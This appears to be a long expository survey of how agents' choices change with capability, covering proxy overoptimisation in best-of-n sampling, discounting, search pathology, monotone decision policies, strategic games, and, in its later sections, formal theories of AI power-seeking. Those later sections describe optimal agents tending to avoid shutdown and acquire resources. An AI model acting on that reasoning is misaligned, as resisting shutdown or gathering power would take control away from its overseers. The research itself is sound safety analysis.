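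Tests of the method used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 harder ones, and BIG-Bench Hard many kinds of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Penalty alone |
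|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 and raised the peak by about 3 points. It helped less on the harder tests, for which the network had seen no training examples. On those tests, the system did best when it ignored the proxy and picked the most typical answer.

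In one case, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, detailed solution with the wrong result. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty worked less well when Yu and colleagues used a network that reproduced the proxy's representations more accurately. They attribute this to its accuracy on unfamiliar answers as well as familiar ones, which made the unfamiliar ones harder to detect.

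### A more patient agent

An agent can look further ahead by giving more weight to later payoffs, which means having a higher discount factor γ. A payoff t periods away has weight γᵗ.

Suppose an agent can open a mine or keep a farm. Compared with the farm, the mine costs 1 more this year, earns 5 more next year and costs 6 more the year after, when the agent has to clean up the site. The mine's advantage is

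−1 + 5γ − 6γ² = (3γ − 1)(1 − 2γ),

which is positive only when γ is between 1/3 and 1/2. An agent with a lower γ keeps the farm because the earnings come too late. An agent with a higher γ keeps the farm because it cares about the cost of the clean-up. As the agent becomes more patient, it switches to the mine and then back to the farm.

Descartes' rule of signs implies that the number of discount factors at which two plans tie is no more than the number of times the difference between their payoffs changes sign over time. If one plan has lower payoffs at first and higher payoffs in every later period, the difference changes sign only once, so an agent that switches to that plan as it becomes more patient never switches back. The mine's advantage goes from negative to positive to negative, so the agent could switch twice.

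The reversal also depends on the agent having to accept the clean-up along with the mine. If it could walk away before the clean-up, it would open the mine at every γ above 1/5. The example is therefore consistent with Quah and Strulovici's result that a more patient agent never has reason to stop a project earlier, because that result assumes the agent can stop at any time.

With longer plans, the agent's choice can switch any number of times as the discount factor rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that for any finite list of discount factors, there is a problem with two plans in which the better plan changes at each value on the list and nowhere else. They state the result for lists of even length, so the agent ends with the plan it started with. One plan gives a single immediate reward of 1. The other gives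 rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, so its value at discount factor γ is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. With enough periods, one can choose these rewards so that the polynomial crosses 1 at exactly the listed discount factors.

### When more patience stops changing the choice

In a finite decision process, which has a finite number of states and actions, the switching eventually ends. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that for these processes, at least one policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal.

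Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof in three steps. First, the value of a policy in each state equals the immediate payoff plus γ times the average value of the next state. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Second, the difference between the values of two policies is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Third, there are finitely many pairs of policies and states, so there is a last discount factor below 1 at which any two values cross. Beyond it, the ranking of policies in every state stays the same.

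*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that the same argument divides the range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy also gives the highest long-run average payoff per period. A policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal, because the average ignores anything that happens only during a finite stretch of time. For example, two policies that eventually earn the same amount per period have the same average even if one wastes the first hundred periods.

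A Blackwell optimal policy is best at every discount factor above some value, but another policy can tie with it at one of those discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three policies worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², where γ is the discount factor. The policy worth 1 is best for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but the third policy ties with it when γ is exactly 3/4. An agent with that discount factor might choose the third policy, which is not Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is the value above which every best policy is Blackwell optimal, so in this example it is 3/4.

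The problem determines how close this point is to 1. Suppose an agent can take 100 now or receive 1 in every period from the next one onwards. The stream is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers it only when γ exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990. If the immediate payment is 1,000, γ has to exceed about 0.999. Raising the payment further can move this point arbitrarily close to 1 without adding any states.

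The threshold can also approach 1 as the number of states grows. An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) periods ahead. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier constructions with n states and random transitions in which this number has to reach the order of 2^(n/3). With 60 states, that is about a million periods. The requirement grows more slowly with n if the process has no randomness and the agent only needs the best long-run average. In that case, if all payoffs are whole numbers and the largest has size W, looking 8Wn³ periods ahead is enough.

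Blackwell's theorem therefore ensures that a sufficiently patient agent stops switching, but an observer may not know whether a given agent is patient enough. This matters for claims that apply only to far-sighted agents, such as some results on power-seeking. For a finite set of problems that each end after a fixed number of steps, a single discount-factor threshold below 1 is enough for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to language models that reason step by step. With a mild enough discount, any policy that is best for a given task would also be best without discounting.

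### Looking more moves ahead

An agent may care fully about the future but lack the computing power to trace every plan to its end. A chess program, for example, examines positions a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good each one is. It then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. Programs that use this method, called minimax, usually play better when they search more deeply. But in some games a deeper search leads to worse moves, unless it reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this search pathology, or lookahead pathology.

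The discovery came from attempts to explain why searching ahead works. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) traces it to work by Dana Nau in 1979 and Beal in 1980, which showed that minimax can amplify errors in the estimates.

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated pathology in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each containing a random 1 or 0. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally. When a single square is left, the player who moved last wins if it contains a 1. To estimate who is winning, the program counts the remaining 1s.

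Nau calculated the probability that the program would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one. With up to seven moves left, deeper search tended to raise this probability. In longer games, deeper search lowered it increasingly often, unless the search reached the end of the game. Deeper search lowered the probability even though it used better estimates, which become much more accurate towards the end of the game.

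A simplified calculation shows how the errors grow. Suppose the program misjudges one position in ten, each position offers two moves, and wins and losses are mixed as in Pearl's game. If the player to move has really lost, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program must judge both correctly, and it fails 19 per cent of the time. If the player to move can really win, the program errs only if it overlooks every winning move, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. Searching one move deeper therefore makes errors more common in lost positions and less common in won ones. But the two kinds of error alternate from move to move, and over two moves the increase outweighs the reduction, so the error rate rises from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent after two moves and to between 18 and 20 per cent after four.

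The calculation assumes that neighbouring positions are independent, as they are in Pearl's game. In chess, a position that is good for one player usually leads to others that are also good for that player, so a single misjudgement is less likely to change the result of the search. *Research Re* (2024) reports that studies of game-playing programs have found a strong correlation between deeper search and better play, and that deeper search works poorly when a position's value is only weakly related to the values of its successors.

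In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) examined another possible cause: a program may be unable to recognise a win until the very end. Abramson ran the same program with two ways of estimating positions. Deeper search made its play worse when it recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree of possible moves, but not when it could also recognise them higher up.

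*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later work that combined these explanations. Pathology is most severe when each position offers many moves, the values of neighbouring positions are weakly related, and the estimate can take only a few distinct values. Most real games do not have all three properties throughout. But *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports pathology in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a single-player game of sliding numbered tiles into order.

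Deeper search can lead an agent to worse actions even when it has no opponent. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko et al., 2003) demonstrated this in the 8-puzzle, using estimates with two properties that usually make them reliable. The estimates never overstate the number of moves left to reach the goal, and they never fall by more than one after a single move.

Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the result to Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous. The method builds its tree of possible moves gradually and rates each move by the average result of the lines it has tried. They studied artificial games in which one wrong move can lose the game, and proved that more search can make the method's choices worse even if it evaluates every position perfectly. This happens because the average includes many lines that a good player would never follow, and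 deep in the tree these lines look much the same whether the first move was good or bad.

The theorem covers only a search that spreads its effort almost evenly over the possible moves. For a search of 1,000 positions with results worth only 1 or −1, the exploration setting must be at least about 8,500. But pathology also appeared in experiments under a wide range of other conditions. Unforgiving positions are common in real games, too: in 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning. With unlimited search, the method finds the best move, so the pathology affects an agent that has the computing power to search further, but not far enough for its estimates to converge.

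## When choices unfold over time and other agents respond

An agent that acts repeatedly changes the conditions of its later choices. For example, what it invests this year affects what it can afford next year. A Markov decision process models this. In each period the agent observes a state s, such as its wealth, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The state and action determine the probability of each next state. If capability is part of the state, the question is whether the best action rises with the state.

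Suppose an agent is either poor or rich. It earns 12 in each period it is rich and nothing when it is poor. It can invest at a cost of 5, and its discount factor is 0.9. The table gives its chance of being rich in the next period.

| State now | Without investing | With investing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 30% |
| Rich | 40% | 90% |

In the last period the agent has no reason to invest, and being rich is worth 12 more than being poor. One period earlier, investing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 12 = 5.4 to a rich agent and 0.9 × 0.2 × 12 = 2.16 to a poor one. Investing costs 5, so only the rich agent invests. Being rich in that period is therefore worth 12 − 5 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 12 = 15.64 more than being poor. With more periods to go, this advantage grows towards 25, but even then investing is worth only 4.5 to a poor agent, which is less than it costs. So in every period before the last, the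 agent invests only when it is rich.

The pattern depends on how wealth affects the return to investing. If investing raised a poor agent's chance from 10 to 60 per cent and a rich agent's from 70 to 90 per cent, only the poor agent would invest.

### Conditions for a policy that rises with the state

Light (2019), in *Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes*, sets out sufficient conditions that go back to Topkis:

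- The reward rises with the state and has increasing differences in the state and the action.
- A higher state or action never lowers the probability that the next state will be at or above any given level.
- A higher state never shrinks the amount by which a higher action raises that probability.
- A higher state removes no actions, and any actions it adds are above the existing ones.

The version of the example in which investing helps the poor agent more breaks only the third condition.

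The proof works backwards through the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state and V(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s onwards. Number the states from 1 to n, and suppose that v, the value of each state in the next period, never falls as the state rises. Then

E[v(s′)] = v(1) + Σ (v(k) − v(k − 1))·P(s′ ≥ k), with k running from 2 to n.

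Each difference v(k) − v(k − 1) is zero or positive, and each probability has increasing differences in the state and the action, so the weighted sum does too. Adding the reward preserves this property, so the best action rises with the state. The current value also rises with the state, because an agent in a higher state can take the action it would have taken in a lower one and do at least as well. The same argument therefore applies to each earlier period in turn. If the problem has no last period, the values converge as the number of periods grows, and their limit has the same properties.

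Saving is a simple application. An agent with wealth s that saves a consumes s − a and gets utility u(s − a). Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, so saving one more unit reduces a richer agent's utility by less. The reward therefore has increasing differences. Next period's wealth depends only on savings and random income, and a richer agent can save any amount that a poorer one can. All four conditions hold, so a richer agent saves at least as much. Hopenhayn and Prescott (1992) used Topkis's theory in this way to study investment and growth in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Stationary Distributions for Dynamic Economies*.

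Smith and McCardle (2002), in *Structural Properties of Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, generalise the backward argument to other properties of the value function. The property must be preserved under addition, multiplication by a positive number, and limits, and also when the agent chooses the best action, which is harder to ensure. Supermodularity is preserved if it holds for states and actions jointly. The opposite property, under which activities compete, can be lost. Suppose an agent can own two tools, each worth 2, and can hire a helper who is worth 1 if the agent has no tools, 0 if it has one and −1 if it has both. Each tool competes with the helper, and neither tool affects the other's worth. But once the agent makes the best hiring decision, its payoff is 1 with no tools, 2 with one and 4 with both. The first tool adds only 1, because it replaces the helper, and the second adds 2,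 so the tools have become complements.

When there are only two actions, a policy that rises with the state switches from one action to the other at a threshold. In an example from the course notes *monotone mdps*, a machine's running cost grows with wear, and the operator can replace the machine for a fixed sum. The operator replaces it once wear passes a certain level. The notes also use inventory management to show that the conditions are not necessary, since the best order falls steadily as stock grows even though the value of the firm's position neither always rises nor always falls.

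These results compare actions in a given state, but a change in capability also alters which states the agent later reaches. Light shows that if the policy rises with the state, and higher states and actions lead to higher later states, then a higher starting state raises the expected action in every later period. In the first version of the example, the effect of initial wealth fades but never reverses. An agent that starts rich invests with probability 100, 90 and 82 per cent in the first three periods, compared with 0, 10 and 18 per cent for one that starts poor.

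Light proves a similar result for patience. If the four conditions hold and the set of available actions rises with the state in the strong set order, a more patient agent (one with a higher discount factor) takes a higher action in every state, and its expected action is higher in every period. The agent that opened a mine at middling patience but kept its farm at low or high patience does not meet these conditions, because the mine leads to a better state next year and a worse one the year after.

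### Soon after a change and long after it

An agent that has just become more capable may not yet have adjusted everything it does. According to the Le Chatelier principle, which the economist Paul Samuelson brought from chemistry into economics in 1947, its response is larger in the long run than in the short run.

Suppose a laboratory chooses amounts of research staff l and equipment k, and t measures the skill of its staff. If staff and equipment are complements, the payoff is tl + kl − l² − k². If they are substitutes, the payoff is tl + 6k − kl − l² − k². The laboratory can change the amount of staff immediately but needs a year to change the amount of equipment.

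| Case | Activity | Before | Soon after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, t rises from 3 to 6 | Staff | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| | Equipment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Substitutes, t rises from 6 to 9 | Staff | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| | Equipment | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If staff and equipment are complements, the extra staff make equipment more useful, and the new equipment then makes staff more useful. If they are substitutes, the extra staff make equipment less useful, so the laboratory gets rid of some equipment, which leaves more for staff to do. The principle covers both cases because reversing the scale for equipment turns substitutes into complements, and t still favours only staff.

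Earlier versions assumed, as here, that the agent can change some activities freely and others not at all. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2025) allows almost any adjustment cost. The agent starts at a best option x₀, its capability rises, and moving to x then costs C(x − x₀). The payoff before this cost must satisfy the usual complementarity conditions, quasisupermodularity and single crossing. If cancelling all the upward changes in a plan, or all the downward ones, never raises the cost, the agent has a best choice at or above x₀.

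The proof takes any best choice x′ and replaces it with its join with x₀. This cancels the downward changes, so it cannot raise the adjustment cost. It also cannot lower the rest of the payoff. Since x₀ was best at the old capability, it was at least as good as its meet with x′. By quasisupermodularity, the join was then at least as good as x′, and by single crossing this remains true at the new capability. So the join is also a best choice.

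For the long-run response to be at least as large as the short-run one, the adjustment cost must satisfy a stronger condition: it never rises when any single change is brought closer to zero. This condition allows fixed costs, so an agent may not respond at first. With complements, full adjustment is worth 3 to the laboratory. If making any change in the first year cost more than 3, the laboratory would change nothing that year, and an observer might wrongly conclude that skill has no effect.

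Dekel and colleagues show with an example why the stronger condition is needed. An agent's best choice moves from 0 to 2, but in the short run any increase must be at least 3. Its payoff from choosing x is −(x − 2)², which is −4 if it stays at 0 and −1 if it moves to 3. It therefore overshoots to 3 and later comes back to 2.

The result also holds for an agent that plans ahead and incurs a cost each time it adjusts. Ties aside, its choices stay between the old best option and the new one. They move steadily towards the new one if capability rises once and then stays constant, the payoff is supermodular, and the adjustment cost is constant over time and is the sum of a separate cost for each activity. A proof using the Bellman equation would usually also require each of these costs to be convex, which rules out fixed costs. A series of short-sighted agents moves in the same direction and,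 under further conditions, no faster than an agent that plans ahead.

When these conditions hold, an early observation shows the direction of the eventual change and gives a lower bound on its size. Otherwise, it may do neither. The translator who could take small commissions or write a book, two activities that interfere with each other, did neither when her skill was below 0. Suppose her skill rises from just below 0 to 3, but she needs a year to win a book contract. She takes commissions in the first year and drops them when the contract arrives. An observer who saw only the first year would expect her to keep taking commissions.

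### When one agent's effort encourages another's

When other agents respond to an agent's choices, their new choices change what is best for it. In a supermodular game, each player's own activities are complements, and a higher choice by one player raises the others' gain from choosing higher, or leaves it unchanged. Each player's best reply therefore rises or stays the same when the others choose higher.

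*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) includes arms races among its examples. Suppose two countries each choose a stock of arms, and t measures the productivity of their arms factories. Each country's best reply to a rival stock of y is t + (2y − 6), with the bracketed part limited to between 0 and 6. When t is 1, the game has three equilibria, in which both countries hold 1, 5 or 7. When t is 2, they hold 2, 4 or 8.

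The smallest and largest equilibria rise with t, as Milgrom and Roberts prove for supermodular games in which a parameter favours higher choices. The middle one falls from 5 to 4, but the countries would not move to it. If both hold 5 when t rises to 2, each replies with 6, then 8, and stays there. Vives and Vravosinos explain the general result that repeated best replies lead from any old equilibrium to a new one at least as high. The increase can be much larger than the change in t.

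Milgrom and Roberts also prove that the smallest and largest equilibria bound the eventual results of a wide range of learning processes, so the bounds apply even if the players can't calculate an equilibrium. The bounds can be far apart, as they are here. Whether a game is supermodular again depends on how strategies are ordered. Their arms race over several years is supermodular when they rank strategies by the stock of arms in each year, but not when they rank them by yearly spending on new arms.

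### When one agent's effort discourages another's

Choices are strategic substitutes if a higher choice by one player makes the others want to choose lower. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each unit costs 3 to make, each firm produces 3 units. If firm A's unit cost falls to 2, A produces about 3.67 units and firm B about 2.67. The theory of supermodular games predicts both changes once the analyst reverses the order on B's output.

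But if B's cost also falls, from 3 to 0, A produces only 2.67 units, less than before either firm improved. In the reversed order, A's improvement pushes towards a higher choice and B's towards a lower one, so the theorem doesn't apply. To predict what any one agent will do, an observer needs to know how much each has gained, not just that all of them have become more capable. With three or more firms, reversing orders fails even when only one firm improves, for the same reason as with three competing activities.

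In some games, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total of all players' choices. Vives and Vravosinos report that such a game has a single equilibrium if each player's best reply falls as the others' total rises, but by less than one unit for each extra unit. The analyst can then calculate how that equilibrium changes, although the direction of the change still depends on the details.

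### A contest in which the response reverses

In a contest for a prize, a rival's effort can first encourage an agent and then discourage it. Suppose the prize is worth 16, each unit of effort costs 1, and the agent's chance of winning is its own effort e divided by total effort. Against a rival effort of r, its payoff is

16e/(e + r) − e.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 16r/(e + r)² = 1, so the best reply is e = 4√r − r when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The best replies to rival efforts of 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 4, 3 and 0, respectively. Against a weak rival, the agent can win most of the time with little effort. A stronger rival makes it work harder to keep its lead, until their efforts are equal. Beyond that, each unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less, and the agent gradually reduces its effort to zero.

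Neither theory applies because the cross-derivative of the payoff, 16(e − r)/(e + r)³, is positive when the agent is ahead (e > r) and negative when it is behind. A rival's extra effort therefore encourages the agent to work harder if it is ahead but discourages it if it is behind.

Now let the rival also choose its best effort, and suppose it becomes more capable, so that each unit of effort costs it less.

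| Rival's cost per unit | Rival's effort | Agent's effort | Agent's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 | 25% | 6 |

The rival's effort rises steadily with its capability, while the agent's rises and then falls, approaching zero only as the rival's cost does. Total spending rises as a weak rival catches up, peaks when the two are evenly matched, and falls as the rival pulls ahead, so an observer who saw only the catching up might wrongly expect spending to keep rising.

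### When agents foresee a shift in power

In the contest, each side responds to the other's present strength. If one side expects the other to become much stronger, it may attack first, even though both would prefer a peaceful bargain. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem as one of the main explanations for war between rational states. Robert Powell later showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie many versions of it.

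Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer must divide an asset that yields 10 this year and 90 in total over later years. If they go to war, each side loses 10 and the winner takes the whole asset. The incumbent's probability of winning is 0.8 if they fight now and 0.3 if they fight next year.

If the incumbent attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If it waits, the newcomer can expect 0.7 × 90 − 10 = 53 from a war next year and will accept no less in a bargain. That leaves the incumbent at most 37 from later years and 10 from this one, for a total of 47, so it attacks. The newcomer then expects only 10 from the war.

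Both would do better if the newcomer could commit to giving the incumbent all of this year's yield and 65 of the later 90, which would leave the incumbent with 75 and the newcomer with 25. But the newcomer could expect 53 by fighting next year, so the incumbent has no reason to believe the promise.

In general, the incumbent attacks if

(p − p′)V > (1 − p)v + 2c,

where p and p′ are its chances of winning now and later, v is this year's yield, V is the later yield and c is each side's cost of war. The left side is what the incumbent loses from the shift in power. The right side is the most that the newcomer can offer now, beyond the incumbent's expected share from fighting, plus the total cost of war. In the example, 45 exceeds 22.

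If the newcomer's chance of winning rose only from 20 to 40 per cent, the left side would be 18 and the incumbent would prefer a bargain. The newcomer could then expect at least 0.4 × 90 − 10 = 26, more than the 10 it gets when its chance is about to rise further. So it gains by limiting its own growth, provided that the incumbent can see the limit and the newcomer cannot easily remove it. The argument also assumes that both sides know the odds, that a war settles the matter for good, and that no outside authority can enforce a promise.

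### An AI that declines to acquire power

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a different reason for restraint, which is that what an agent creates to gain power may turn on it. Gans considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the model, an agent can take all the resources of anyone weaker. The AI starts with no power and can buy a strength of y, from 0 to 1, at a cost of c(y).

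If the people at each level of strength hold more resources than the AI must spend to overtake them, it acquires enough power to take everything. Suppose 100 units of resources are spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, and reaching strength y takes 40y² units. Near y = 1, the AI spends 80 units per unit of added strength and gains 100, so it overtakes everyone. If reaching strength y takes 100y² units instead, the AI stops at y = 1/2, because going further would use more resources than it gains. The AI must also fund each step from what it has already taken, so the first step has to be free.

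Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI now faces the same control problem as the humans who built it. A control problem arises when a new AI has different interests from its creator, ends up stronger, and wants more than the total held by the creator and everyone else who is no stronger than the creator. The specialist would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never creates it. It still creates AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power of their own. Those AIs have the same reason not to create a power specialist.

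One objection is that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over the power it gathers. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. Another objection is that an AI might improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, but accepts that the reason for restraint disappears if it is.

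The conclusion also depends on the specialist being certain, or nearly certain, to turn on its creator. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a million paperclips without a specialist, a billion with a loyal one, and none with a disloyal one. If it maximises the average number of paperclips, it creates the specialist whenever the chance of loyalty exceeds one in a thousand. An AI that became better at controlling what it creates could therefore decline to create a specialist at first and create one later, with no change in its goal.

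## Predicting power-seeking without knowing the goal

Gans asked whether an AI with a known goal, making paperclips, would acquire power, but much of the worry about AI concerns agents whose goals nobody knows. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that all computation and physical action requires space, time, matter and energy. He concluded that almost "any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*). In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers treat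 most of these as forms of power.

### Many goals or growing capability

Instrumental convergence compares agents with different goals but the same capability, while comparative statics compares agents with the same goal at different levels of capability. The fear that AI systems will seek power once they are capable enough draws on both comparisons, but the result of one doesn't determine the result of the other.

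| Agent | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acquires | Acquires | Does without |
| B | Acquires | Does without | Acquires |
| C | Does without | Acquires | Acquires |

At every level of capability, two of the three goals favour acquiring resources, so acquiring is convergent throughout. But they are not always the same two, since A stops acquiring when it becomes strong, and B stops and later starts again. Conversely, suppose that one agent in ten starts to acquire resources at middling capability and never stops, while the other nine never start. Then no agent stops acquiring as it becomes more capable, but acquiring is not convergent at any level because most goals never favour it.

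Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, suggests that convergence becomes stronger as agents become more competent. Two powerful chess programs are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose choices reflect their individual quirks. This gives a reason to expect a capable agent's search to find its best plan, but which plan is best may change as the agent becomes more capable.

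### Counting goals by swapping rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops a formal theory of what is best for most goals. It uses Markov decision processes with finitely many states and does not specify the reward function, so a goal can be any assignment of rewards to states.

In the main example, an agent can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't undo its choice. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these states as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one of them but must leave the other after a single period.

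They measure the power that a state s gives the agent by

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ)·E[V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the most the agent can earn from s onwards and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which it can't influence. The average runs over reward functions, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per period. Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Being switched off then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Either of the two further states in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The state on the left where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can use the other state only every second period.

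These numbers depend on how likely each reward function is. If only the switched-off state could ever carry a reward, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim that holds for any distribution over reward functions. Any reward function can be turned into other versions by reassigning the same rewards to different states. "Most" reward functions favour going right over going left if, in every set of versions related in this way, at least as many favour right as favour left.

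The proof swaps the rewards of the two rooms, state by state. If going left was better before the swap, going right is better after it, because whatever the agent could do on the left it can also do on the right. Each assignment of rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner. The argument requires that the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, with only the names of the states changed. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of states. When both conditions hold, the result applies at every discount factor.

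To see how large the effect is, suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and the five states where it can spend the long run have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 120 possible orders, going right is the only best choice in 56, going left in 30 and switching off in 28, and the other 6 are ties. If the order is random, going right is the most likely choice, but the agent does something else about half the time.

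For agents that maximise long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues need to assume less symmetry, because only patterns of behaviour the agent can keep up forever affect that average. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, while staying on leads to many states where the agent could settle, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most favour avoiding the ghost that would end the game at once, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. The result concerns where agents end up, not how they get there, and Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it.

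Their example can also show that patience makes the powerful option more common across goals but can lead a particular agent away from it. If rewards are assigned to states at random, an agent that cares only about the next period is equally likely to go left, go right or switch off. Among agents that care only about the long run, going right is clearly the most common choice. But an agent might get 10 for entering the right-hand room, 1 for each period in the left-hand state where it can stay, and nothing elsewhere. It would go right when γ is below 10/11 and left when γ is higher, so becoming more patient would lead it to the less powerful room.

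### Agents that fall short of the best choice

Trained AI systems rarely make the best possible choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. An agent's behaviour depends on some parameter, such as the reward function used in training. The behaviour is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can switch the agent's choice from an outcome in the first set to one in the second.

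They illustrate this with a Pac-Man game that can end in three ways: Pac-Man is killed by a ghost, gets an apple or gets a cherry. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. Death is best in two of them and survival in four. Each order that favours death can be turned into two different orders that favour survival, by swapping death's value with either the apple's or the cherry's. In general, if each parameter setting that leads to set A can be rearranged into n settings that lead to set B, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

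Many kinds of agent meet this condition. One is a learner that tries five actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats the one that seems best. For any one action, at least four times as many reward settings lead the learner to favour one of the other four as lead it to favour that action. An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random also survives two times in three, although it pursues no goal. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its parameter doesn't change what it does.

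Turner and Tadepalli use the game Montezuma's Revenge to connect retargetability to capability. The player starts in a room that is hard to leave. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave it under any reward function based on the items it collects, so no choice of such rewards can retarget it to the rest of the game. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough to reach many rooms and remembers how to return to them, so it can pursue whichever items the designers reward. Most possible collections of items require leaving the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a useful training method should work for many tasks. If they are right, a growing share of reward functions will lead to power-seeking as training methods improve.

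Their argument describes how the share of goals that lead an agent to seek power changes when the agent goes from being unable to use power to being able to, as when agents that couldn't leave the room begin to do so. It doesn't settle what happens when an agent that can already gain power becomes more capable. They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern, such as an AI whose goals match human interests or one that can be retargeted only between immediate actions, not final outcomes.

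### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Both theories represent goals as rewards or other parameters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many final outcomes. Each plan gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and picks the plan with the highest average utility.

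Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that satisfies three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the distribution favours no outcome. Second, every region of possible utility functions has a positive probability. Third, the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. A power relation counts as convergent if it predicts the agent's choices under every such distribution.

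Tarsney defines four ways that position a can give more power than position b. "Relabelling" means swapping outcomes the same way in all of b's lotteries, so that it no longer matters which outcomes the agent can influence.

| Condition for a to give more power than b | Probability that a random agent chooses a |
|---|---|
| a offers every lottery that b offers, and others | More than one half |
| All of b's lotteries lie strictly inside a's set | 1 |
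| a offers all of b's lotteries after relabelling, and others | At least one half |
| All of b's lotteries lie strictly inside a's set after relabelling | More than one half |

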